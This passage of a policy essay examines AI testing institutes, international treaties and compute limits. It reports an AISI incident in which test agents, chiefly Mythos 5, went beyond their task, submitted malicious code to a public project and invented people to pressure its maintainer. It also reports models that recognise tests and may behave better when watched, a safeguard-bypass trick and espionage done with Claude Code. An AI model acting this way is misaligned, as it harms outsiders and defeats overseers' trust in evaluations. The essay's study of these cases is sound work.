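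*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The article also quotes the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Running the test is cheap at these prices, but the expert labour needed to build the next one is scarce.

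The conditions favoured the models. AISI had turned off their safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. A customer using the public version against a company with alert staff would find this harder. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure suggests the range was not trivial, and criminals who steal a model's weights would face no safeguards.

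AISI said the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for hacking. One way for a model to earn this rating is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI wrote that definition, so a government institute was checking the models against a company's threshold because the government had not set one.

CAISI's best-known report, from September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights on its own servers, so it didn't need the company's permission. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. That gap is too large to dismiss as noise. But the administration had ordered the study of Chinese models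 and used it to warn people against them. A testing body that answers to politicians may scrutinize some developers more than others.

### The test that reached real people

On 28 July 2026 AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a research system. They found that AI agents in a routine hacking test had been acting against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* says staff stopped the tests and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the agents' activity had begun on 25 July.

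AISI had run the test 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent went beyond its task in ways that affected outsiders, and AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, though it admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

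Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. They were trying to solve the puzzle, which AISI had made harder than it intended. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going outside the permitted area, but agents also left that area when the instructions were correct. AISI had left the internet connected so that agents could download tools, had switched off the developers' safeguards, and had no system for watching the test as it ran. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and says it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

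AISI has since restricted internet access and begun adding monitoring that can block an agent during a test. In an October follow-up, AISI (2026) said a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

The incident is evidence against treating government testing as a harmless first step while a country debates stronger rules. To find the limits of what a model can do, testers remove its protections and give it a difficult goal, and these conditions are also the most likely to produce an accident. The incident is weaker evidence that officials are less competent than companies, because models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google were involved in similar incidents in 2026, and AISI found and published its own.

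### Models that recognise tests

To find out how common this behaviour was, AISI then put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises offline (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Each exercise had a permitted target, and the researchers recorded whether the model attacked anyone else. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Anthropic's later models did so in 1% or fewer, and Opus 5.5 never did.

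These figures may overstate progress, because the later Anthropic models also suspected much more often that they were being tested. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. The researchers could not tell whether the newer models are safer or just behave better when they think they are being tested. For GPT-6 Astra, the test may instead have overstated the danger. In 89% of runs it wrote in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it may have attacked people it believed were imaginary and might have spared real ones.

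Asking a model what it would do is easier, but a regulator who relied on the answers could approve a model that behaves differently in practice. The same researchers recreated the July incident and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. When they asked Mythos 5 directly, it mostly answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. When they let it carry on working, it attacked in every run they observed. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

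### Access by consent

No British law obliges a developer to let AISI test a model, and AISI cannot stop a release. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, shortly before the launch, and published its findings about two weeks after the launch. Had the results been worse, AISI could have warned OpenAI and ministers, but OpenAI would have decided whether to release the model. American testing is also officially voluntary. The European Commission is the exception because it can legally demand access to a model and order it off the market. Some bills in Congress would also give outside evaluators legal force.

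Voluntary access works as long as developers expect to gain from it. They get free expert testing and some reassurance for customers and governments. But an institute may worry that publishing a damaging report will cause it to lose access to the next model, and outsiders can't tell whether this affects what it writes. AISI also does joint research with Google DeepMind, one of the companies it tests. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

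Even a cooperative developer controls much of the evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues could read the models' full reasoning, and say they could not have understood the incident without it. They suspect that training rewarded finishing the task too strongly, but could only test this indirectly because they lacked information about how the companies had trained the models. A law requiring companies to hand over training records would help more than a larger budget.

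### Finding danger and defining safety

An institute can prove that a model has a dangerous ability by watching it succeed. If a model succeeds in all 12 of 12 independent runs, its true success rate on that range is above about 78%, with 95% confidence. Proving that a model will *not* do something is much harder. If testers run 300 independent exercises and see no attack on an outsider, they can rule out only attack rates above about 1%, with the same confidence. The model might still attack outsiders as many as 10,000 times if customers gave it a million similar tasks.

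More runs would reduce this figure, but the calculation also assumes that the exercises resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. Models that recognise tests undermine the second assumption, and extra runs would not fix this. Engineers can certify a bridge by testing a few parts and calculating the rest from a theory of how materials behave, but nobody has a comparable theory for neural networks.

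McGinnis is still right that officials can't define a finished friendly AI, and companies can't either. His doubt that officials could write clear requirements is now only partly justified. Governments can require security precautions when a model passes a particular hacking test, because they have hired scientists who can build and run the test. Britain has also adopted the research grants he proposed. In July 2025, AISI announced a £15 million fund, with outside partners, for research on making AI systems behave as intended.

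This knowledge would support a rule that a developer must protect a model's weights and restrict access to it once tests show that it can break into well-defended networks, but not a safety certificate like the one Scherer proposed. The tests also go out of date quickly. Zero Energy took five months to build, and the first models to beat it did so the first time AISI tried them, so a law that named a specific test would need a way to replace it within months.

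## Would rival states accept limits, and could they check each other?

Rival states have signed several statements about the risks of AI since 2023 but have accepted hardly any limits on it. If they agreed to limit very large training runs, they could probably check the big data centres, provided both sides let inspectors in. Small hidden projects and better algorithms would be much harder to deal with. When McGinnis dismissed a treaty, he combined the objection that states would not hold back with the objection that nobody could verify whether they had, though either could be true without the other.

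### Why a race rewards carelessness

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of competitors who know that haste is dangerous and hurry anyway. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how careful to be. The model uses these quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.
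- *s* is a team's level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 to 1. At 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team scores *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

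Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams choose the same *s*, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/µ. But it also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

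*s* = µ/(*en*)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. When µ and *e* both equal 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster, and five teams choose 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams choose complete safety and the chance of disaster falls to zero, but five teams still face a 60% chance.

Nobody has measured µ or *e* for real AI developers, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes that the first AI decides everything. The model is more useful for showing why a promise is not enough. With two teams and full enmity, each can expect a payoff of 0.25 from the race and 0.5 if both take every precaution, so both would gain from an agreement. But if one team keeps the agreement and the other secretly lowers its safety to about 0.82, the cheating team wins two-thirds of the time,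 its expected payoff rises to 0.54, and the honest team's falls to 0.33.

According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, the economist James Miller similarly thought that every nation would be better off avoiding a race to AGI, but that most would break a treaty against one because a secret programme would be so easy to run. He also suggested that a country losing the race might launch a nuclear first strike, even if retaliation would kill most of its people. He thought companies could behave similarly, with each developer taking a risk because it expects another to take it first.

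### Could the danger bring states together?

By 2009, several people had argued that regulation would fail because countries compete, and some pointed to the spread of nuclear weapons. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) looked for differences between AGI and nuclear weapons. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, one difference is that AGI could upset the balance of power more than any earlier technology, which might lead governments to cooperate more than usual.

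Shulman and Armstrong (2011) compared controlling AI with controlling nuclear weapons. A new nuclear power is a limited threat to other states, because they can deter it or rely on an ally that can. An AI that rapidly improved itself would endanger every state as soon as anyone built it, either by accident or by giving its owner military dominance. States therefore have more to gain from controlling AI, but they would also find it harder, since AI research needs only skilled people and computers, and a state that cheated successfully might become too strong to punish.

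This argument works only if leaders believe in the danger before they see it. Shulman and Armstrong admit that history offers little evidence of how leaders would behave. Manhattan Project scientists considered whether an atomic bomb test might set the atmosphere on fire, but informal calculations suggested this was extremely improbable. So nobody had to decide whether a decisive weapon was worth a serious risk of killing everyone. Sotala and Yampolskiy also cite Mark Gubrud, who expected automation to make countries more self-reliant and cooperation harder.

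A government's willingness to accept limits also depends on what it expects to win. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that two rivals might agree to warn each other about large training runs if neither was sure that a lead would last. A government that expected a short lead to become permanent would have no reason to give up that lead, although its rival might welcome the warning. Experts disagree about which situation the United States and China are in. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025) presents a debate over whether AGI would overturn the nuclear balance or mainly give more people destructive abilities. In the second case, terrorists and criminals would threaten both governments, giving them more reason to cooperate.

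### What governments have done since 2023

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit. The signatories acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". That is more agreement about the danger than the early pessimists expected at this stage, but the declaration did not require any signatory to accept limits.

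A year later, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a real limit, but it is narrow, neither country can easily check the other's compliance, and both probably wanted to keep it anyway. The agreement fits the conclusion of Lamberth and Scharre (2023), who reviewed past arms control and judged that a total ban on military AI was unworkable but that states could forbid particular uses if they defined those uses clearly and could verify compliance.

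Agreement was harder to reach at the Paris summit in February 2025. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The British government had nearly the opposite complaint, that the text did not go far enough on national security or on how global governance would work in practice. The refusals show that even a vague text had become hard to agree on, but because the statement contained no limits on advanced AI, they don't show that either country would reject well-designed limits.

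That July the Trump administration published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*. Days later the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) see the offer as a way for Beijing to write the rules and slow the United States while China catches up. China does have that motive, but a country that is behind may also sincerely want a limit because it expects to lose the race. American export controls, meanwhile, are meant to hold China back without its agreement.

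The US military has also resisted limits from its own suppliers. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use the company's model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

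An early online essay, *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, predicted that the militaries of powerful countries would not leave AI research in private hands indefinitely, and that the US military might eventually confiscate a project from a company such as Google. The Pentagon has not gone that far, but it wants to decide for itself how it uses a private company's model. This is evidence that it would not accept limits easily, but it is not conclusive, because a contractor's conditions bind only one side. A government that refuses to give up a weapon on its supplier's terms might still give it up if its main rival did the same.

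British Prime Minister Andy Burnham made the newest proposal on 30 November 2026. He said that humans must always keep control of AI, and that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, so Britain can put the compact to the governments whose agreement it needs. Disclosure and independent checks would go further than the Bletchley Declaration if the members made them binding. So far, Burnham has proposed only principles, which no other leader has to accept.

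Governments have mostly acted as the early assumption that rivals will not hold back would predict. But that assumption left too little room for the possibility of restraint, since Washington and Beijing have both acknowledged the danger and accepted one narrow limit.

### Does holding back make a country weaker?

In a 2025 essay, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri argued that countries that drop their safeguards to stay ahead make themselves and each other more vulnerable. Opponents of limits usually assume the opposite, that rules make a country less secure by slowing its developers.

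A government that gives up safety rules to gain one month gets little for it, because a lead of a few months does not last. A rival can also use a poorly protected model against the country that built it. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to carry out 80 to 90% of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. About four of the intrusions succeeded. Stricter checks on customers and better protection of model weights would make such attacks harder, and neither requires China's consent.

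The argument is weaker for rules that slow research itself. A country that delayed its best model for a year would be no better protected against a dangerous system built abroad. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want a worldwide halt. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China stopped, they think the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

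### A treaty from before compute limits

The most detailed early scheme was the treaty Grant Wilson proposed in 2013 in *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law*. It covered AI, bioengineering and nanotechnology together because Wilson expected the three to merge and thought new dangers might appear later. He designed its inspections when the AI industry hardly existed.

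The treaty would start from the precautionary principle, which holds that governments should act against a serious hazard before science is certain about it. Many treaties use a weak version, in which uncertainty is merely no excuse for delay. Wilson's version would oblige states to act once his body of experts raised a concern, and anyone who wanted to continue the work would have to rebut their finding. If nobody could estimate the probability of a catastrophe, the experts could still require modest precautions against the worst case, such as an approved failsafe in any superintelligent AI with control over weapons.

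The experts would include scientists, lawyers, officials and members of civil society groups. They could require permits, impose safety rules or ban a technology. States could overrule them by a majority or two-thirds vote, and could pass treaty changes that bind all members by a similar vote. Wilson took this from the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, under which two-thirds of the parties can tighten limits on a chemical. He also suggested special courts with scientifically trained judges, because ordinary courts struggle with dangers that nobody can safely test.

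To check compliance, laboratories above a certain level of danger would register with an international authority, announce certain work in advance and open their records to inspectors. States would also have to keep the number of dangerous laboratories low enough to oversee. This approach suits AI better now than it did in 2013, because only a few companies train frontier models. But it would miss developers who don't register. Wilson proposes ways to inspect known laboratories and trace equipment such as DNA synthesisers, but no equivalent way to find an AI developer working secretly at home.

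A treaty would also need an institution to start it, and Wilson and Baum (2013) reviewed the candidates in *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies*. The UN General Assembly produces the most global treaties, but only states and certain UN bodies can put an item on its agenda. The World Health Organization had concluded just one treaty, on tobacco. Wilson and Baum thought a new international body might be best. They also warned of "treaty fatigue", because poor countries lack the staff for more treaties and some rich ones dislike international law or don't want to pay for it.

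### An inspectorate for AI

In May 2023 the leaders of OpenAI wrote that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. The agency would inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, and restrict how developers used their models. The next month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he favoured the idea.

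The IAEA comparison is less encouraging than it sounds, because the agency mainly inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers don't have to accept the same inspections, but an AI agency would have to inspect the leaders in AI. The closer precedent is the treaties under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other. Under one, thirty Americans lived for thirteen years beside a missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari describe this arrangement in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, then turn to the records of 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015.

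They found that two-country treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time, while treaties among many countries used an international organisation about half the time. International inspectors relied on remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as the parties' own inspectors did. For AI, they recommend constant monitoring of power use, chip exports and cloud computing. An anomaly in the data would automatically trigger a site visit, because states are reluctant to accuse a country with a powerful friend. They would give the job to a new organisation, built more like the chemical weapons inspectorate in The Hague than like the IAEA.

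Such an organisation would have trouble hiring. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, against $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at frontier AI companies. It would also have to judge what chips were being used for, because the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Chemical weapons inspectors rarely face that problem, since a substance like sarin has no civilian use.

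The nuclear record gives some reason for optimism about checking compliance. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the strongest widely used systems for nuclear inspections, missile limits and test bans. But those systems had faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating, and undiscovered violations would not appear in the record. Weaker systems did fail. IAEA inspectors used to concentrate on the sites that states had declared, and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb while under inspection, which led governments to strengthen the rules.

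Baker concluded that, if governments prepared, verifying compliance with rules on large training runs could become about as hard as problems nuclear inspectors had already managed. Engineers would need to develop secure and affordable ways of checking chips without exposing what they were computing. Governments would also need to set up a limited system early and give it the legal powers to expand quickly, since all the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones.

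### A compute limit, step by step

Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose the strictest detailed limit. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, an AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, until somebody knows how to do it safely. The United States and China would lead the agreement through a joint council and press other countries to join. No one could train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of what they estimate DeepSeek used for R1. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. People could keep using existing models.

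Governments would begin by making a register of chips. They would find existing chips by combining sales records, compulsory reports, intelligence, electricity data and tips from whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The limit is 16 because that many H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, if each ran at 40% of full speed, or about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

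Inspectors would then go into the monitored facilities. Their basic task would be to tell whether chips were training a new model or running an existing one. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuous physical access at first, and to rely more on tamper-resistant mechanisms in the chips later.

Rival states could check each other using the method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which assumes that the developer will cheat if it can get away with it. Each chip's built-in software would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in its memory. The developer would keep a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the weights. Inspectors would not need to read the model itself, because they would work mainly with hashes, which are short codes computed from a file that change if the file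 is altered.

An inspector who found a snapshot would ask for the matching transcript. The two sides would then securely rerun parts of the training to check whether it produced those weights. If it did, the transcript would show how much computing the developer had used. A snapshot with no valid transcript would be evidence of an undeclared run. Shavit notes that how to make transcripts practically impossible to forge is still an open research problem.

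Inspectors would only need to check a sample of the chips. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and has secretly used 1,000 of them for a forbidden run. If each of those 1,000 holds a snapshot from the run, inspectors who pick 300 chips at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

The coalition could respond to a detected violation with sanctions and visa bans, and Scher and colleagues say it should disrupt the project if necessary. This might work against a small country. Against the United States or China, sanctions could be too slow, and disrupting a data centre by force could start the war that Miller feared. An agency that followed the IAEA's practice would refer the matter to the UN Security Council, where both countries have a veto.

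The speed of training makes this worse. At the same 40% of full speed, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could pass 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours and reach 10^26, roughly the scale of a frontier model in 2025, in 29 days. Under Shavit's scheme, inspectors look for violations over the past few months. Daley points out that an inspector who discovers a run after the developer has trained and copied the model can report it but is too late to warn anyone. A monitored facility would therefore need constant checks, and inspectors would need to be able to have the chips switched off within days.

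### Hidden chips

A state that wanted to cheat would probably avoid the monitored facilities. It would need about 290 H100s to reach 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. These chips would cost about $9 million at the price Scher and colleagues give, and would draw less than half a megawatt. Smugglers may have moved several hundred times that many chips into China in 2024. Shavit acknowledged in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the security features his scheme requires, and that governments might never find some of those chips.

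Nuclear inspectors have long faced the same problem with undeclared sites, but chips are harder to detect in one respect, because they don't give off radiation as uranium and plutonium do. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP is well behind the frontier, so one small hidden run would not by itself be a catastrophe. Secretly training a model with 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would take about 29,000 chips, which are much harder to hide. The low limit in the MIRI draft gives a wide safety margin, but governments can enforce it fully only if they can find clusters the size of a small office's computer room.

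### Secrets

Inspectors who can see enough to catch a violation may also learn things that the inspected state has good reason to hide. A record of when chips run and fail can show how fast a laboratory works and how reliable a country's computing is. Some of the same data centres also serve intelligence agencies and armed forces. Daley adds that a rival could keep the data and learn more from it later with better AI. Governments release less data because they fear such exposure, which makes the other side suspicious.

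Early on, Shulman suggested using AI inspectors that would have access to everything but be allowed to report only violations, so a state could admit them without giving up its secrets. That would be very attractive if both sides trusted the AI. But nobody can yet prove what a model will do, and neither government is likely to trust a model the other has built.

The other result comes from the race model, in which Armstrong and colleagues found that the danger was lowest when teams knew nothing about anyone's capability. With two teams, full enmity and µ equal to 2, teams that know nothing take every precaution. If each knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 33%. If both know everything, it rises to 42%, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay in front. A treaty that revealed who was ahead but set no limits could therefore increase the danger. This is a reason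 to worry about agreements that provide only for warnings, but it is a weaker objection to a binding limit, which would keep the leader from cutting safety.

### Better algorithms

A treaty limit on compute would go out of date just as a fixed threshold in a national law would. At Ho's best guess for the pace of algorithmic progress, a legal run of just under 10^24 FLOP would, in two years, produce a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. Checking Shavit's logs would reveal no violation, because the run would be within the limit.

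Scher and colleagues would therefore also forbid research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, and would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and other means. McGinnis's objection applies almost unchanged here, since a researcher can work out a better algorithm with a notebook and a few chips. Testing an idea at a large scale would still take many chips, so the limit would slow research even if some researchers evaded the ban. But if AI agents did the research themselves, they could do it on chips that inspectors had approved for running existing models. Inspectors would then have to know what the agents were working on, as well as whether any training was taking place.

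### How much certainty is enough

Dodge and Hochberg believe that no scheme of this kind could work against China. They argue that American companies would obey a treaty because American courts would enforce it, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not obey it. They also say that no one can inspect or cap computing time or model weights. They propose denying China chips, equipment and cloud computing as broadly as possible.

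Their point about courts is serious, and it is why any agreement would need inspectors and not just promises. Their claim about computing time is less convincing, since Shavit's method is designed to measure it. If governments can track chips well enough to keep them from China, they can already do part of the counting a treaty would require. But a treaty would also need inspectors working inside China with its government's permission. Dodge and Hochberg make a stronger point about the Treaty of Versailles. Other countries knew that Germany was breaking it but lacked the will to act.

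There is also no technical answer to how reliable the checks must be. When the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1963, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt each side could tolerate, and no expert had calculated either. The talks produced a treaty that left out underground tests, which were the hardest to tell from earthquakes. Opponents of a full ban also stressed that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge cavity, which was possible but difficult. Opponents of an AI treaty could cite hidden clusters and split training runs in the same way, and supporters could be just as selective in arguing that the checks would work.

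Daley proposes that both sides test the monitoring methods together before committing to positions. A group of scientists spent two decades doing this for nuclear tests, and their work later went into the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. American and Chinese engineers could start on the equivalent for chips without any agreement on limits, but they would need to finish much faster.

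## Are research bans and moratoria still judged unworkable?

Hardly anyone now proposes a ban on AI research in general, and most of the early objections to one still hold. Proposals to halt or limit only the most powerful systems have far more support than they had before 2015, even from the leaders of OpenAI, but no government has adopted one. Such measures would be easier to enforce than a research ban because they restrict large training runs or finished models rather than knowledge.

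### Early plans to restrict research

Joy wanted scientists to give up whole lines of inquiry, but he thought compliance would be harder to verify the more forbidden work looked like legitimate work. Military and civilian nuclear research had been fairly easy to separate in 1945, but robotics, genetics and nanotechnology had widespread commercial uses. Inspectors would have to look inside companies and computer networks, and Joy expected strong resistance from people protecting their privacy and trade secrets. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that the technologies were inevitable, and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead.

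Joy also wanted scientists to take an oath and speak out about dangerous work. Many AI researchers have spoken out since 2023, but few have stopped working. In July 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed an open letter asking the US government to pace AI development, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. He still runs OpenAI's research. Signing the letter and staying may be consistent, since a company can replace a researcher who quits, while a law would bind its competitors too. But his staying suggests that McGinnis was right to doubt that an oath would be enough.

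Posner proposed his federal review board in *Catastrophe* (2004), where he argued for weighing the costs and benefits of dangerous research. He valued human extinction at $600 trillion, which he considered a low figure. An experiment with a one-in-ten-million chance of causing extinction each year would therefore have an expected cost of $60 million a year, which a board could compare with the benefits. One of his examples was a particle accelerator that might, in theory, create matter that would destroy the Earth. Physicists could put a rough upper limit on that risk from natural collisions in space. Nobody has a comparable way to estimate the risk from an AGI project, so Posner's board would have had to guess it.

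The review boards that Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox proposed would have worked best at universities. American universities have such boards for research on human subjects largely because the government requires them for studies it funds. A Stanford institute has tried something similar for AI, withholding some grants until the researchers completed an ethics review. But frontier models now come from companies that spend their own money and don't need a university's permission. A review board for these companies would need legal authority over them, which would make it much like the licensing agency that Altman asked for in 2023.

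### Has any society given up a technology like this?

Sotala and Yampolskiy rejected relinquishment mainly because they knew of no general-purpose technology that anyone had given up for good. The historical cases mostly support this reasoning but leave more room for a temporary halt.

Japan restricted guns without abolishing them. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the best-known account, Noel Perrin describes how the Tokugawa government gathered gunsmiths in a few places in the early 1600s and required official approval for their orders. This was closer to licensing than to relinquishment, and it lasted until American warships arrived in 1853. China's Ming court ended its great ocean voyages in the 1430s and at times banned private overseas trade. Smuggling continued, and the court partly lifted the ban in 1567.

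In both countries, one government controlled the whole territory and saw no foreign rival that would quickly punish it for falling behind. These cases are therefore not counterexamples to McGinnis's argument, because he objected to relinquishment "in a world of competing sovereign states".

Biological weapons are a better test because the United States gave them up in 1969, in the middle of the Cold War. Joy thought the Americans had understood that such weapons took enormous effort to create but that terrorists or hostile states could then copy them easily. The same is true of a frontier model, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train and fits on a portable drive. But the United States lost little by giving up biological weapons because it already had nuclear ones, while a country that gave up advanced AI would lose much more. The Soviet Union also secretly expanded its own biological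 weapons programme.

CFCs had good substitutes, as Sotala and Yampolskiy pointed out. They were also unusually easy to monitor, because anyone with the right instruments could detect a violation in the air without entering a factory. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China. Satellites can detect the heat from a large data centre, but a new algorithm leaves no such trace.

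In *Close the Gates*, the physicist Aguirre (2024) adds human cloning and the genetic engineering of human embryos to the list of technologies that people have chosen not to pursue. In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of babies, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. Other countries did not rush to copy him, so one violation need not start a race. But these technologies are easier to forbid than AI because their uses are much narrower and many people find them repugnant.

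The survey's list omits the most encouraging precedent for a moratorium. In July 1974, leading American biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers generally complied until a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced the halt with safety rules in February 1975. Gene splicing was a general method with many uses, so it is possible to pause part of such a technology temporarily. But the field was small and relied mostly on public grants, the halt lasted only about seven months, and AI companies would be giving up much more than those biologists did.

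### From research to large training runs

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter that asked for much less than Joy had. It called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. Other AI research could continue. Developers were to use the pause to write shared safety rules that outside experts would audit.

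Musk, Russell and thousands of others signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause on training AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4". No major developer announced a pause, and Musk launched xAI in July 2023. Altman said the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause. He had a point, because the letter did not explain how to measure whether a system was more powerful than GPT-4 or how anyone would check compliance. Within eight months, governments held the Bletchley summit and set up testing institutes, but ChatGPT had already put AI on their agenda, so it is hard to say how much the letter contributed.

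Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. In an essay for *Time* that month, he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armed forces. States would shut down the big computing clusters, track every GPU sold, and cap training compute, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. They would also have to be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

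Thirteen years earlier, McGinnis had reported that the institute considered relinquishment infeasible and wanted the government to stay out. Yudkowsky had since come to expect that almost any superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. If he is right, a halt may be worth attempting even if it is unlikely to succeed. A reader who puts the risk at 1% could reasonably think the threat of war is worse. No government took up his proposal, though his institute has since turned much of it into the draft treaty with a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

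In September 2024, Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, tried to show how a lasting limit might work. His example caps the training of any neural network at 10^26 FLOP, including the computation used to prepare its data and build any earlier models it relied on. It also caps the speed at which a network can run at 10^16 operations a second, which is meant to keep AI from thinking too fast for people to supervise.

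Aguirre takes a leaked estimate that GPT-4 needed about 5.6 × 10^14 operations per token, and assumes that matching the speed of human thought takes about seven tokens a second. At that rate, the model needs 3.9 × 10^15 operations a second, so the cap would let it run at about two and a half times human speed. A smaller model could run much faster under the same cap, and a company could run many copies in parallel. Aguirre accepts that a collection of permitted models might become superhuman, but expects people to find such a system easier to understand than one giant network.

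He would first have the United States ask companies not to exceed the training limit, while regulators registered every run above 10^25 FLOP. Large clusters would need regular permission from a remote "custodian", such as the chip maker, to continue computing. The United States would then negotiate an agreement with China and other chip-making countries under which a UN agency could enforce the limits by refusing that permission.

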